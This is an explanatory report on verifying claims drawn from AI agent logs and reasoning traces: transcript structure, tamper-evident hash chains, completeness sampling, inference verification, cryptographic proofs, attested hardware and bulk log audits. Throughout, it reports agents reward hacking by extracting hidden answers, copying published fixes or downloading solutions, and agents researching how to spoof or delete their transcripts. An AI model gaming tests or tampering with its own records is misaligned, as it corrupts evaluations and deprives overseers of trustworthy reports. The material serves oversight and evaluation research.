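# Verifying Conclusions Drawn from AI Logs and Reasoning Traces That Someone Else Produced

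## What a verifier receives and what has to be shown

AI systems leave records while they run, and much of what outsiders know about how these systems behave comes from reading those records afterwards. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a company announces that its agent solved 60 of 100 programming tasks without cheating, and gives an outsider a folder with one file for each task. The outsider has to decide whether the files support the announcement. The company is the *developer*, which built the system and, as in most such cases, holds the records. The outsider is the *verifier*, a person or body that assesses a conclusion from records it did not generate.

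Some public rankings already depend on checking logs that someone else produced. Terminal-Bench, which ranks AI agents on command-line tasks, requires submitters to provide the logs of every passing attempt. Its maintainers use an AI system to search those logs for passes the agent did not earn. They introduced this requirement after they and their users found several such passes.

### The parts of a transcript

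A *log* is any record made while an AI system runs. It can include prompts, the model's replies, tool output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*). A *transcript*, also called a trace or trajectory, is the ordered log of one run of a system on one task. The folder holds 100 transcripts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, but a verifier has to establish that each one is complete.

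Suppose one of the tasks asks the agent to repair a program that miscalculates dates. Its transcript would have roughly these parts:

| Part | Source | In the date task |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Benchmark, scaffold and model provider | "Repair the date function; do not edit the tests", plus a list of tools |
| Reasoning | Model | A paragraph guessing that the fault lies in leap years |
| Tool call | Model | A command to open a file |
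| Tool result | Environment | The text of the file, or an error message |
| Submission | Model | The repaired program |
| Grade | Grader | "Pass", after a set of hidden tests runs without failure |

The model only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies tools and prompts and runs the loop in which the model acts. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffold carries it out in the environment (the computer, files and websites that the task involves) and returns the result to the model. The rows from reasoning to tool result then repeat, from a few times to thousands. The grader may be code, a person or another model. The evaluation harness surrounds all of this. It starts the runs, calls the grader and usually writes the log file, so whoever operates the harness also controls the record.

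The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer or between its actions. Outsiders sometimes get only a summary of it.

The agent's instructions are harder to establish than the table suggests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that instructions come from the benchmark (the fixed set of tasks and solutions), the scaffold and the company that provides the model, and that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can take some work. Instructions from different sources may also conflict. In one evaluation they cite, the benchmark's prompt asked the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. A verifier who saw only one of those prompts would probably misjudge the agent.

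Knowing where a piece of text came from can also settle whether a pass counts. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues searched 364 transcripts from ForgeCode, the agent then ranked first on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a pass rate of 81.8%. Some runs involved a notes file called AGENTS.md, which on two tasks contained the exact answers that the grader checked for. Stein and colleagues concluded that the scaffold had covertly fed the model the answers. When they replaced the results of runs that referred to the file with those of the next-best submission using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7%, enough to drop the agent to 14th place. That figure is an estimate, since a run could refer to the file and still be legitimate. According to Terminal-Bench's maintainers, however, ForgeCode's agent builds the file at the start of a run, and in several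 instances it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. They rescored those runs to zero. On either account the passes are not evidence of skill, but the accounts differ on whether the scaffold supplied the answers or the agent found them during the run.

*Reward hacking* is obtaining a passing score by a route the task's designers did not intend. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides the cases in its own logs into two kinds. In solution contamination, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring, for instance by adding logic to a program only to satisfy the tests. Terminal-Bench uses "cheating" only for what submitters do, such as the company that stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program file.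 Other bodies also use the word for the model's conduct. A developer that says "without cheating" is therefore making a claim about its own conduct as well as its model's, and a transcript may show no sign of solutions stored in the scaffold's code.

### From the event to the published claim

Each step from the agent's work on the date program to the announcement can fail in its own way. The harness records the run. Someone selects the records to pass on, and perhaps redacts or summarises them. A person or a program then reads them, and somebody makes a claim.

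The run itself may be defective. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price, so even a complete and accurate transcript of an agent failing that task would be poor evidence about the agent.

A log can omit the evidence a verifier needs. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. If the harness saved the conversation but not the state of the database, the verifier has only the agent's claim as evidence. Storage settings can also leave out data. Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, by default keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the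 first few calls and for calls that end in an error, according to its *Log Files* documentation. An agent might also interfere with its own record. Redwood Research found that agents in the test that led to an attack on the company Hugging Face had researched how to spoof, edit or delete their transcripts.

Selecting transcripts for a good reason can still mislead. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before a worked analysis of why agents were doing badly on hacking exercises, which left 1,247 transcripts. That filter is sensible for a study of how often models refuse a task, but it would hide every crash if the transcripts were used to support a claim about reliability. Selection can also create a misleading result. Suppose an agent has a 26% chance of solving any one of the 100 tasks on a single attempt, and the developer runs each task three times and hands over the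 best attempt. The expected number of solved tasks is then 100 × (1 − 0.74³), or about 60, and every file is genuine. Engineers report this kind of figure openly as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, but it misleads a reader who takes it for the success rate on one attempt.

At the reading step, the volume of text causes errors. A run may fill millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so verifiers rely on *scanners*, automated methods for finding a pattern in logs. The simplest kind searches for keywords. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few, but missed others because models phrase refusals in many ways. Another kind, the *AI judge*, is a language model that labels each transcript according to a written rubric. CAISI's rubric for cheating lists the known risks of each benchmark,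 with examples of what to include and exclude, and adds an "other" category for unexpected cases.

AI judges also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues gave two of them the transcripts, policy text and answer keys from the airline benchmark and asked which failures were the benchmark's fault. Human reviewers had flagged 25 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 and missed two of those 25, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and missed one. By the reviewers' standard, roughly a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were false alarms. That standard is slightly uncertain, because the reviewers made their check after an automated pass had produced a first list, which may make the judges look more accurate than they are. A separate team at Amazon that also checked the tasks by hand agreed with the reviewers on 41 of the 50.

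The last thing to check is the claim. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. The model had often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three figures come from the same runs, and METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. Publishing any one of them without saying how the cheating attempts were counted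 would mislead readers, even if the transcripts were good.

### Four questions

For the folder of 100 transcripts, the verifier's work comes down to four questions:

- Are the records authentic? The runs have to have taken place, with the model the developer names, and nobody may have altered the files since.
- Are they complete? This covers missing runs as well as missing parts of a run.
- Did the reader, human or machine, read them correctly?
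- Does the stated reasoning reflect the basis of the answer?

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the next. The best-of-three folder is authentic but incomplete, and another folder could be complete but altered. Inspect has a function for correcting scores that keeps the old value and records who made the change and why, which helps an honest team. But its documentation also describes a general way to load a log, change it and write it back, so an empty edit history is weak evidence that nobody touched the file.

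A transcript can pass the other three tests and still fail the one about reasoning. For example, the agent's reasoning trace might credit the date repair to a deduction about leap years when the model had in fact memorised the published fix during training. The file could be genuine and complete, and the verifier could understand every line, but the trace would still be wrong about where the answer came from. Researchers use the term *faithfulness* for the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually determined the model's answer. Faithfulness matters because the reasoning is often what makes a transcript worth reading. Only the trace distinguishes an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly from one that never considered it, since, as Kirgis and colleagues note, both produce the same outcome.

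### Why running the test again is often not an option

A verifier that ran the test itself can address some of these doubts. Its own harness wrote the files, so their authenticity and completeness depend mostly on its own record-keeping. It can rerun the task to see whether a strange result recurs, or change a line of the prompt to see whether the answer changes, which gives some evidence about whether the stated reasoning is faithful. Inspect can export the full settings of a past run from its log, in a form that starts a new run with a single command. Rerunning gives the verifier new transcripts but doesn't make it better at reading them.

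The recipient of a folder of logs often can't repeat the tests behind them, partly because they may not have access to the model. The developer may have withdrawn or replaced it, or may never have released the tested version to the public. For METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the raw reasoning trace and a special "railfree" version of the model under a non-disclosure agreement. Someone with an ordinary customer account could not simply repeat those tests.

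The environment may also have changed since the original run. Kirgis and colleagues report that over half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a popular benchmark for web-browsing agents, changed in some way within a single year. An agent that fails a task today may therefore have succeeded on the earlier version of the site.

Cost is also a constraint. The example evaluation that Dubois and colleagues describe consists of 40 hacking exercises with ten runs each, and each run may use up to 2.5 million tokens, so testing one model on one fairly small benchmark could take up to a billion tokens. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading existing logs costs far less than running more evaluations, because a judge reads the text only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its growing context at every step. They are responding to the objection that having the best models read million-token transcripts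 several times, while an evaluator refines a rubric, can itself be prohibitively expensive.

Even with the same model, an intact environment and enough money, a second run may come out differently by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 transcripts of agents repairing real software, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Results on single tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. If each of the developer's 100 tasks had an independent 60% chance of success, totals from repeat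 runs would vary around the reported 60 with a standard deviation of about five. A verifier who reran everything and got 54 would therefore learn little about whether the original claim was honest.

A rerun is also a new event, so it can show what the system tends to do but cannot establish what happened on a particular day, which is what an accident investigator usually needs to know. If the agent deleted a customer's database in March and makes no mistakes in a reconstruction in April, the March transcript may still be accurate.

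## Tests of whether records are authentic and complete

Someone could have edited one of the 100 transcripts after the run, or the harness could have written a false line during it. Some runs may be missing from the folder, and the text may come from a different model than the one the developer named. Engineers have a technique for each of these problems, but most of the techniques work only if someone set them up before the run began.

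### Detecting later edits with a hash chain

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and changing a single character of the text almost certainly changes the value. SHA-256, a widely used one, outputs 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same output. In a hash chain, the software computes each log entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

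A toy function shows why this helps. It starts from 1, and for each new entry it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of letters in the entry and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the agent repairing the date program fetched the answer from the web, and the developer later rewrites the entry that recorded this.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Recomputed hash |
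|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open date file (12 letters) | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | open date file | 19 |
| 2 | fetch answer from web (18) | 7 × 19 + 18 = 151, so 51 | think about leap years (19) | 152, so 52 |
| 3 | run tests (8) | 7 × 51 + 8 = 365, so 65 | run tests | 7 × 52 + 8 = 372, so 72 |

If the developer changes only the text, the verifier recomputes the chain and gets 52 where the file has 51. If the developer corrects that hash too, entry 3 no longer fits, because 65 followed from 51. The developer can carry on to the end and produce a consistent chain that finishes in 72. The verifier can detect this only if somebody outside the developer's control already holds the original final value, 65. (The toy function is also easy to fool, since any 18-letter replacement gives the same hashes. With SHA-256 that trick fails.)

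Cryptographers call a value published in this way a commitment because it fixes the text without disclosing it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, every row of the log holds a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first break as a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or an altered row. As in the toy example, an administrator can rewrite the whole table undetected unless the operator has stored the latest hash elsewhere. The hashes are computed from digests of the contents, not the contents themselves, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases old contents. A developer could use the same design to redact a passage while leaving evidence that it existed.

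Where the commitment is stored matters more than which hash function is used. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain and lists timestamping services and public transparency logs as alternatives, each with its own trust assumptions. But if the developer runs the append-only log, the verifier still has to trust the developer.

Sealing records cryptographically is the most mature of the techniques. *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals the records of agent runs, traces its methods to Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps and to Certificate Transparency, which already works at internet scale. Sealing is also fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds for committing to a model's entire computation trace, which is far more data than a transcript holds.

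Commitments can also reveal that a developer handed over only selected runs. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which ran each task three times and handed over the best attempt, had published a hash at the end of every run, before grading. The verifier would find 300 hashes but only 100 files. But the verifier would not detect a run whose hash the developer never published.

### False entries and second records

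Suppose the harness had written "think about leap years" when the agent was actually fetching the answer. The chain would run 19, 52, 72 from the start, and every check would pass. A chain detects only changes made after an entry is written, so it offers no protection against a dishonest or compromised writer. This risk is not just theoretical, since Redwood Research found agents that had researched how to spoof their own transcripts.

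*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment from *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai and colleagues. They planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small and the cases are artificial, so the outside log's result may not carry over to other systems. The hash chain's result doesn't depend on sample size, because it follows from how hash chains work.

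Zhao also gives a worked example with records made up for teaching. A firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification, and lists three such emails. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through and the agent doesn't control, shows four.

A verifier needs the gateway's record to detect emails that the agent left out of its log. The agent's log for March could be the same whether the agent sent only the approved emails or also sent an unapproved one and left it out. A verifier who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signatures and outside commitments don't help, because the omission leaves the signed entries unchanged. The gateway's record would differ, so the verifier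 can use it to tell the two cases apart.

This works only if the gateway records accurately, the agent cannot bypass it or alter its log, and the record identifies who acted. Zhao's own case fails the last condition because the fourth email came from an account that a person could also use. The verdict on that email remains "undecidable" until some other record shows who sent it. The firm's claim is easier to refute than to support. One authenticated email with no matching approval, in an approval log known to be complete, would contradict the claim, whereas supporting it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records.

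For the folder of programming tasks, a second record might be a cloud company's list of the machines it started or a model provider's list of the requests it received. The website the agent fetched the answer from may also have a server log. When the developer owns both the model and the machines, as the largest AI companies often do, there may be no outside record of this kind unless someone arranged for one.

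### Estimating how much is missing

A verifier who has a second record can estimate completeness by sampling events from it and checking whether they appear in the delivered files. Financial auditors do something similar when they trace independent sources, such as third-party confirmations, into a company's books. A sample drawn from the delivered files would not include any events that the developer left out.

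The verifier draws *n* events at random from the independent source and looks for each one in the delivered records. If a share *m* of the source's events is missing, the chance of finding all *n* anyway is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives the bound

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the verifier finds all of 100 sampled events in the log, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of events are missing. With 20 events, the upper limit is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 events. "95% confidence" means that if the missing share were larger than the limit, a sample with no missing events would occur less than 5% of the time. If one of the 100 events can't be found, the limit rises to about 4.7%, and the verifier should also ask what happened to that event.

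Crude selection is much easier to catch. The best-of-three folder is missing two thirds of the runs, so the probability that five sampled machine starts all appear in it is (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%.

The bound covers only the population sampled. If the developer ran some attempts on its own computers, a clean sample from the cloud company's list is no evidence about those attempts. Even if only three per cent of 10,000 runs are missing, those 300 could be the ones in which the agent cheated. The calculation also assumes that the verifier chose the sample at random and that the developer couldn't see the choice before delivering the files. If whole runs tend to go missing, the verifier should sample runs rather than individual events, because a hundred events from five runs provide little more information than a sample of five runs.

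### Recomputing the model's output

Second records can show that a run took place, but they rarely show which model wrote the text. A company that serves someone else's model might save money by quietly running a compressed copy. A verifier who has the original model's weights (the numbers set by training) can run a logged prompt and reply through the model and check whether it would have produced that reply. This is called *inference verification*, where inference means running a trained model. It takes less computing time than the original run because the model can process a finished text in parallel but must generate new text one token at a time.

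A verifier who reruns a model and demands an exact match with the record would accuse honest developers, because numerical noise can change the output. Processors round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order depends on things like how many requests the server handles at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt produced 80 different outputs over 1,000 runs, even though the model always picked its top-scoring token.

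*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by comparing only the largest of the model's activations (its internal values), which rounding disturbs least. For every 32 new tokens, the company running the model records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and their positions, packed into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes them and accepts the output if the differences stay below set thresholds. In tests on three fairly small models, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU (the processors that run most AI models). However, Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect subtler changes such as quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time).

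A more serious weakness for anyone checking transcripts is that TOPLOC's fingerprints show only that the model processed a text. A dishonest developer could write a transcript by hand, run the model over it and submit valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues describe what TOPLOC provides as proof that a text can be reconstructed, as opposed to proof that the model generated it.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, tests the generation itself. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. A common sampling procedure adds random noise *g* to each score, scaled by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly, which leaves rounding as the only honest source of disagreement. For a logged token *t*, the verifier computes the shortfall

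δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + *T*gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + *T*gₜ).

The shortfall is zero when the logged token is the one the verifier would have picked, which happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. It is small when rounding has decided between two nearly tied tokens. If someone had rewritten a sentence of the reasoning trace afterwards, many of the new tokens would presumably have large shortfalls. However, Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings and bugs, not edited transcripts.

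Token-DiFR averages the shortfalls over many tokens, because a single token carries little information. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the genuine one with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's working memory. When the verifier's hardware differed from the provider's, the basic version of the test could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it could when the hardware matched.

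If the log doesn't include the seed, the verifier can still measure how probable the logged tokens are under the claimed model. Detecting changes such as quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples as it would with the seed, and a cheat can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature until the averages match. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also uses a statistical comparison. It measures how far an output lies from an idealised full-precision run, on the theory that rounding in an honest run gives a stable pattern of distances and a substituted model doesn't.

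Researchers disagree about how much of the noise is unavoidable. Karvonen and colleagues consider exact reproduction rarely achievable in practice. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gave results identical to the last bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, way of splitting the model across GPUs and batch size all stayed the same. Most of these are fixed during a run, so the only extra record needed is the batch size, one integer for each pass through the model. A program running on ordinary CPUs also reproduced the rounding of several generations of Nvidia GPU, and the fullest test of this was one complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model.

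The one exception was certain routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive and did give varying results. I expect both camps are right about their own setting. A verifier who can require the developer to record its full configuration can use a pass/fail check, so cheating can't be passed off as random variation. A verifier comparing companies whose set-ups are unknown still needs statistics.

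Recomputation is already used for open models. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on computers that strangers contributed. Validators used TOPLOC to check the strangers' outputs up to 100 times faster than the outputs were generated. They could check just a random sample, because contributors didn't know which outputs would be checked and risked a penalty on any of them. For a closed model, the verifier needs the developer's cooperation or a trusted body that holds the weights.

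All these methods test only the text the model wrote, not the tool results it received as input. If the developer replaced an error message in a tool result with a success message and generated the rest of the transcript from there, the recomputation would still match.

### Proofs for verifiers without the weights

A developer unwilling to share its weights can supply a cryptographic proof instead. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues set out how this would work for a benchmark score:

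1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic steps, and commits to the weights by publishing their hash.
2. It runs the benchmark as usual and saves each input and output.
3. For each pair it computes a proof that weights with the published hash turn this input into this output.
4. It bundles the proofs, and anyone can check them and recompute the score.

A "zero-knowledge" proof discloses nothing further about the weights. South and colleagues suggest that a developer answer at once and produce the proof later, when someone challenges a particular output. This would suit a verifier who picks a few transcripts at random, though each proof covers only the challenged output. Their demonstrations used small models, up to a copy of GPT-2.

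Proving anything bigger used to take too long to be practical. Ong and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than twice that size, in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. This is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs only about six cents at public prices. Most of the difference from 23 days is because the older estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Solberg puts the improvement over the older system at 40 to 64 times per parameter and token. Proving time still depends heavily on hardware and software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for only 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, on 32 CPU threads.

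Under standard assumptions, a false Sable proof would pass with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰³. But the proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, this version's top choice of next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. The developer therefore has to run the whole-number version from the start, and Sable can't authenticate transcripts that the ordinary version has already produced. Each proof is larger than 100 megabytes. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and around 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of open models.

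Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes per request. But by default each proof checks only one token, and the system does not check random sampling. If somebody cut a reply short, the shortened version would still pass verification, so even FlashProve can show that a record is authentic without showing that it is complete.

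*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to go further and prove replies from unmodified commercial systems, including replies generated with random sampling. If the claim holds, a special version of the model would no longer be needed. The paper is still a preprint by one independent researcher. One version of the system took 450 seconds of GPU time on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the argument that this version hides the weights is unfinished.

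### Attested hardware

*Hardware attestation* relies on trust in a chip instead of mathematics. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip uses a secret key to sign a message that identifies the software in the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, uses this method to let a developer and an auditor run an evaluation together without either seeing the other's secrets.

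The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key, and the chip signs a measurement of the image along with the key. Each party checks the signature against the chip vendor's public key and compares the measurement with that of the image it expects. The developer then sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. This statement goes into a public log. Users can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them has the same hash.

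The verifier learns that this model produced this score on this test, but has to trust the vendor (Amazon in the prototype) and the security of the chip. Researchers have broken into such enclaves, for instance by observing side effects of the computation or manipulating the memory system. The signed measurement at least lets users reject software versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several vendors, which strengthens the evidence for the result but gives attackers more places to steal the weights from.

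The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on comparable processors without one and $0.12 on the GPU, so most of the expense came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues think that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not build that version.

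Schnabl and colleagues also tested question answering, summarisation and toxic replies, with 500 prompts each. These tasks are simpler than an agent's work. An agent that browses the web receives text from outside the enclave, and the chip can't verify that text. The test code in their design outputs only a total score, so a verifier who wanted attested transcripts would need code that outputs them or their hashes. The developer might also run the audit ten times and release only the best result. An enclave relies on its host machine for a network connection, so the host can block the other results, and the threat model excludes attacks that only block communication. To rule out such selection, the verifier would need someone other than the developer to count the enclaves that the developer started.

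## Large studies of evaluation logs

A verifier who is satisfied that a set of logs is genuine and complete still has to find out what happened in the runs. Since 2025, several groups have read agents' logs in bulk, mostly to check whether benchmark scores were misleading. They had usually run the agents themselves, so their results show what a reader can find under good conditions.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) produced the largest collection for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public ranking of agents. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. They published all the logs but analysed only about a tenth of them, 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. For the analysis they used Docent, a tool that applies a written rubric to many transcripts, with GPT-5 as the judge. The rubrics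 covered violations of instructions, tool failures, obstacles in the environment, self-correction, checking of results, and cheating. They later dropped one benchmark because of a fault in its scaffold, so most of their findings about behaviour rest on 1,634 transcripts.

### Passes that agents had not earned

AssistantBench asks agents to answer questions by searching the web. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answer, either in a paper or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In at least two of these cases the agent saw the answer but kept working without using it, so at most six of the eight could be unearned passes.

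CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. In one run, o4-mini searched the code for an axis label that it was supposed to read from a finished plot. In another, DeepSeek V3 typed made-up values into the script after repeated errors. The weakness remained a year later, when *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) described a task that required the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final graph. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, which contained both labels, and skipped the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's version history, found the fix that human developers had written, and copied it, including the explanatory comment.

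In its reviews of cheating, CAISI found similar cases in security tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag, agents found blog write-ups containing the exact flags, as Kirgis and colleagues recount.

All of these cases establish that something happened, and a few confirmed transcripts are enough to do that, even if the evaluation was flawed. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, acting for a simulated airline customer with a budget of $1,000, charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. The transcript came from the scaffold that they later excluded because its file of worked examples contained real test tasks. The leak made the scaffold's scores meaningless, but the agent still made the charge. To judge how much unearned passes inflated a score, a reader needs to know how often they occur, and estimating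 that rate requires knowing how the researchers chose the transcripts and how many cases they missed.

### Failures that were not the agent's fault

Logs also reveal scores that are too low. Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute audited 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cyber tasks. Mohl and colleagues report that one model used the submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of the tasks without attempting them. A grader that checks only submissions would mark these refusals as wrong answers. Other runs in the institute's tests ended abruptly with a refusal, or the model stopped engaging with the task. Relying on the scores alone would have led the institute to underestimate what the model could do. In a safety test, that is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a determined user may find a way around the refusals.

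The τ-Bench Airline study found errors or ambiguities in the benchmark itself, affecting 25 of 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used these patterns to write the rubric for their AI judges. In nine of the flawed tasks, the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy, for example by expecting a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

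The benchmark's usual measure, written pass∧5, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all five of five attempts. For a task with *n* attempts and *c* successes, the estimate is C(*c*, 5)/C(*n*, 5), the fraction of possible sets of five attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The score is the average of these estimates over tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt succeeds on all five only about a third of the time. Across 13 models, the average pass∧5 was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% after Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks.

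Kirgis and colleagues interpret the rise in average score, from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 without flaws, as ability that the original benchmark hid. These averages are equivalent to 10.4 and 10 tasks passed, so the agents passed almost none of the flawed tasks. But removing any 25 tasks that no agent passes would double the average, even if those tasks were fair and merely hard. The interpretation therefore depends on the manual judgement that the removed tasks were broken. The team at Amazon agreed with that judgement in most cases. Nobody repaired the tasks and ran the agents again, so it is unknown whether the agents would score 40% on repaired versions.

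Kapoor and colleagues looked for obstacles such as crashed browsers and missing software. On AssistantBench, they found such obstacles in 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones, a ratio of about 25. Much of that ratio follows from the rubric, which flagged runs that ended without a final answer in a way that suggested a crash. A run without an answer is very unlikely to succeed. On CORE-Bench, the figures were 40.3% for failed runs and 10.6% for successful ones.

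### How much an automated search finds

The studies described so far combined AI judges with extensive human reading. Mohl and colleagues measured how well scanners find benchmark flaws by themselves. They wrote scanners for four flaws: access to the answer, broken tools, answers that are easy to guess, and unclear answer formats. As an example of an unclear format, one CORE-Bench task requires the colour of a line and marks "light blue" wrong because the key has "blue". They developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, froze them, and ran them on a separate set. Two benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, appeared in both sets, but with different tasks. Reviewers then graded a sample of the results. Because real flaws were rare, they included extra transcripts that the scanners had flagged and reweighted the figures to compensate.

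The scanners found confirmed flaws in several widely used benchmarks, but their accuracy varied. Mohl and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the scanner flags, and equals 1 for a perfect scanner. The best score was 0.74, for GPT-5.4 looking for guessable answers, and the worst was 0.14, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 looking for broken tools. Commands often fail in ordinary agent work, and the scanners often lacked the information needed to identify which failures the benchmark's designers intended. CORE-Bench, for instance, leaves software uninstalled on purpose. The scores are also uncertain because they rely on grades from human reviewers who saw the scanners' output before grading.

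When a search finds nothing, the same reasoning applies as for a sample with no missing events, except that the reader may also overlook a flaw. If a flaw is visible in a share *p* of transcripts and the reader recognises it with probability *s*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is

(1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

A reader who never misses the flaw must check 59 transcripts and find no cases to conclude with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than 5% of transcripts. A scanner that misses half of the cases must check 119 and find none. Both figures assume that someone checks every flag, so that false alarms don't count, and that the transcripts are independent, which isn't true of repeated runs of the same task.

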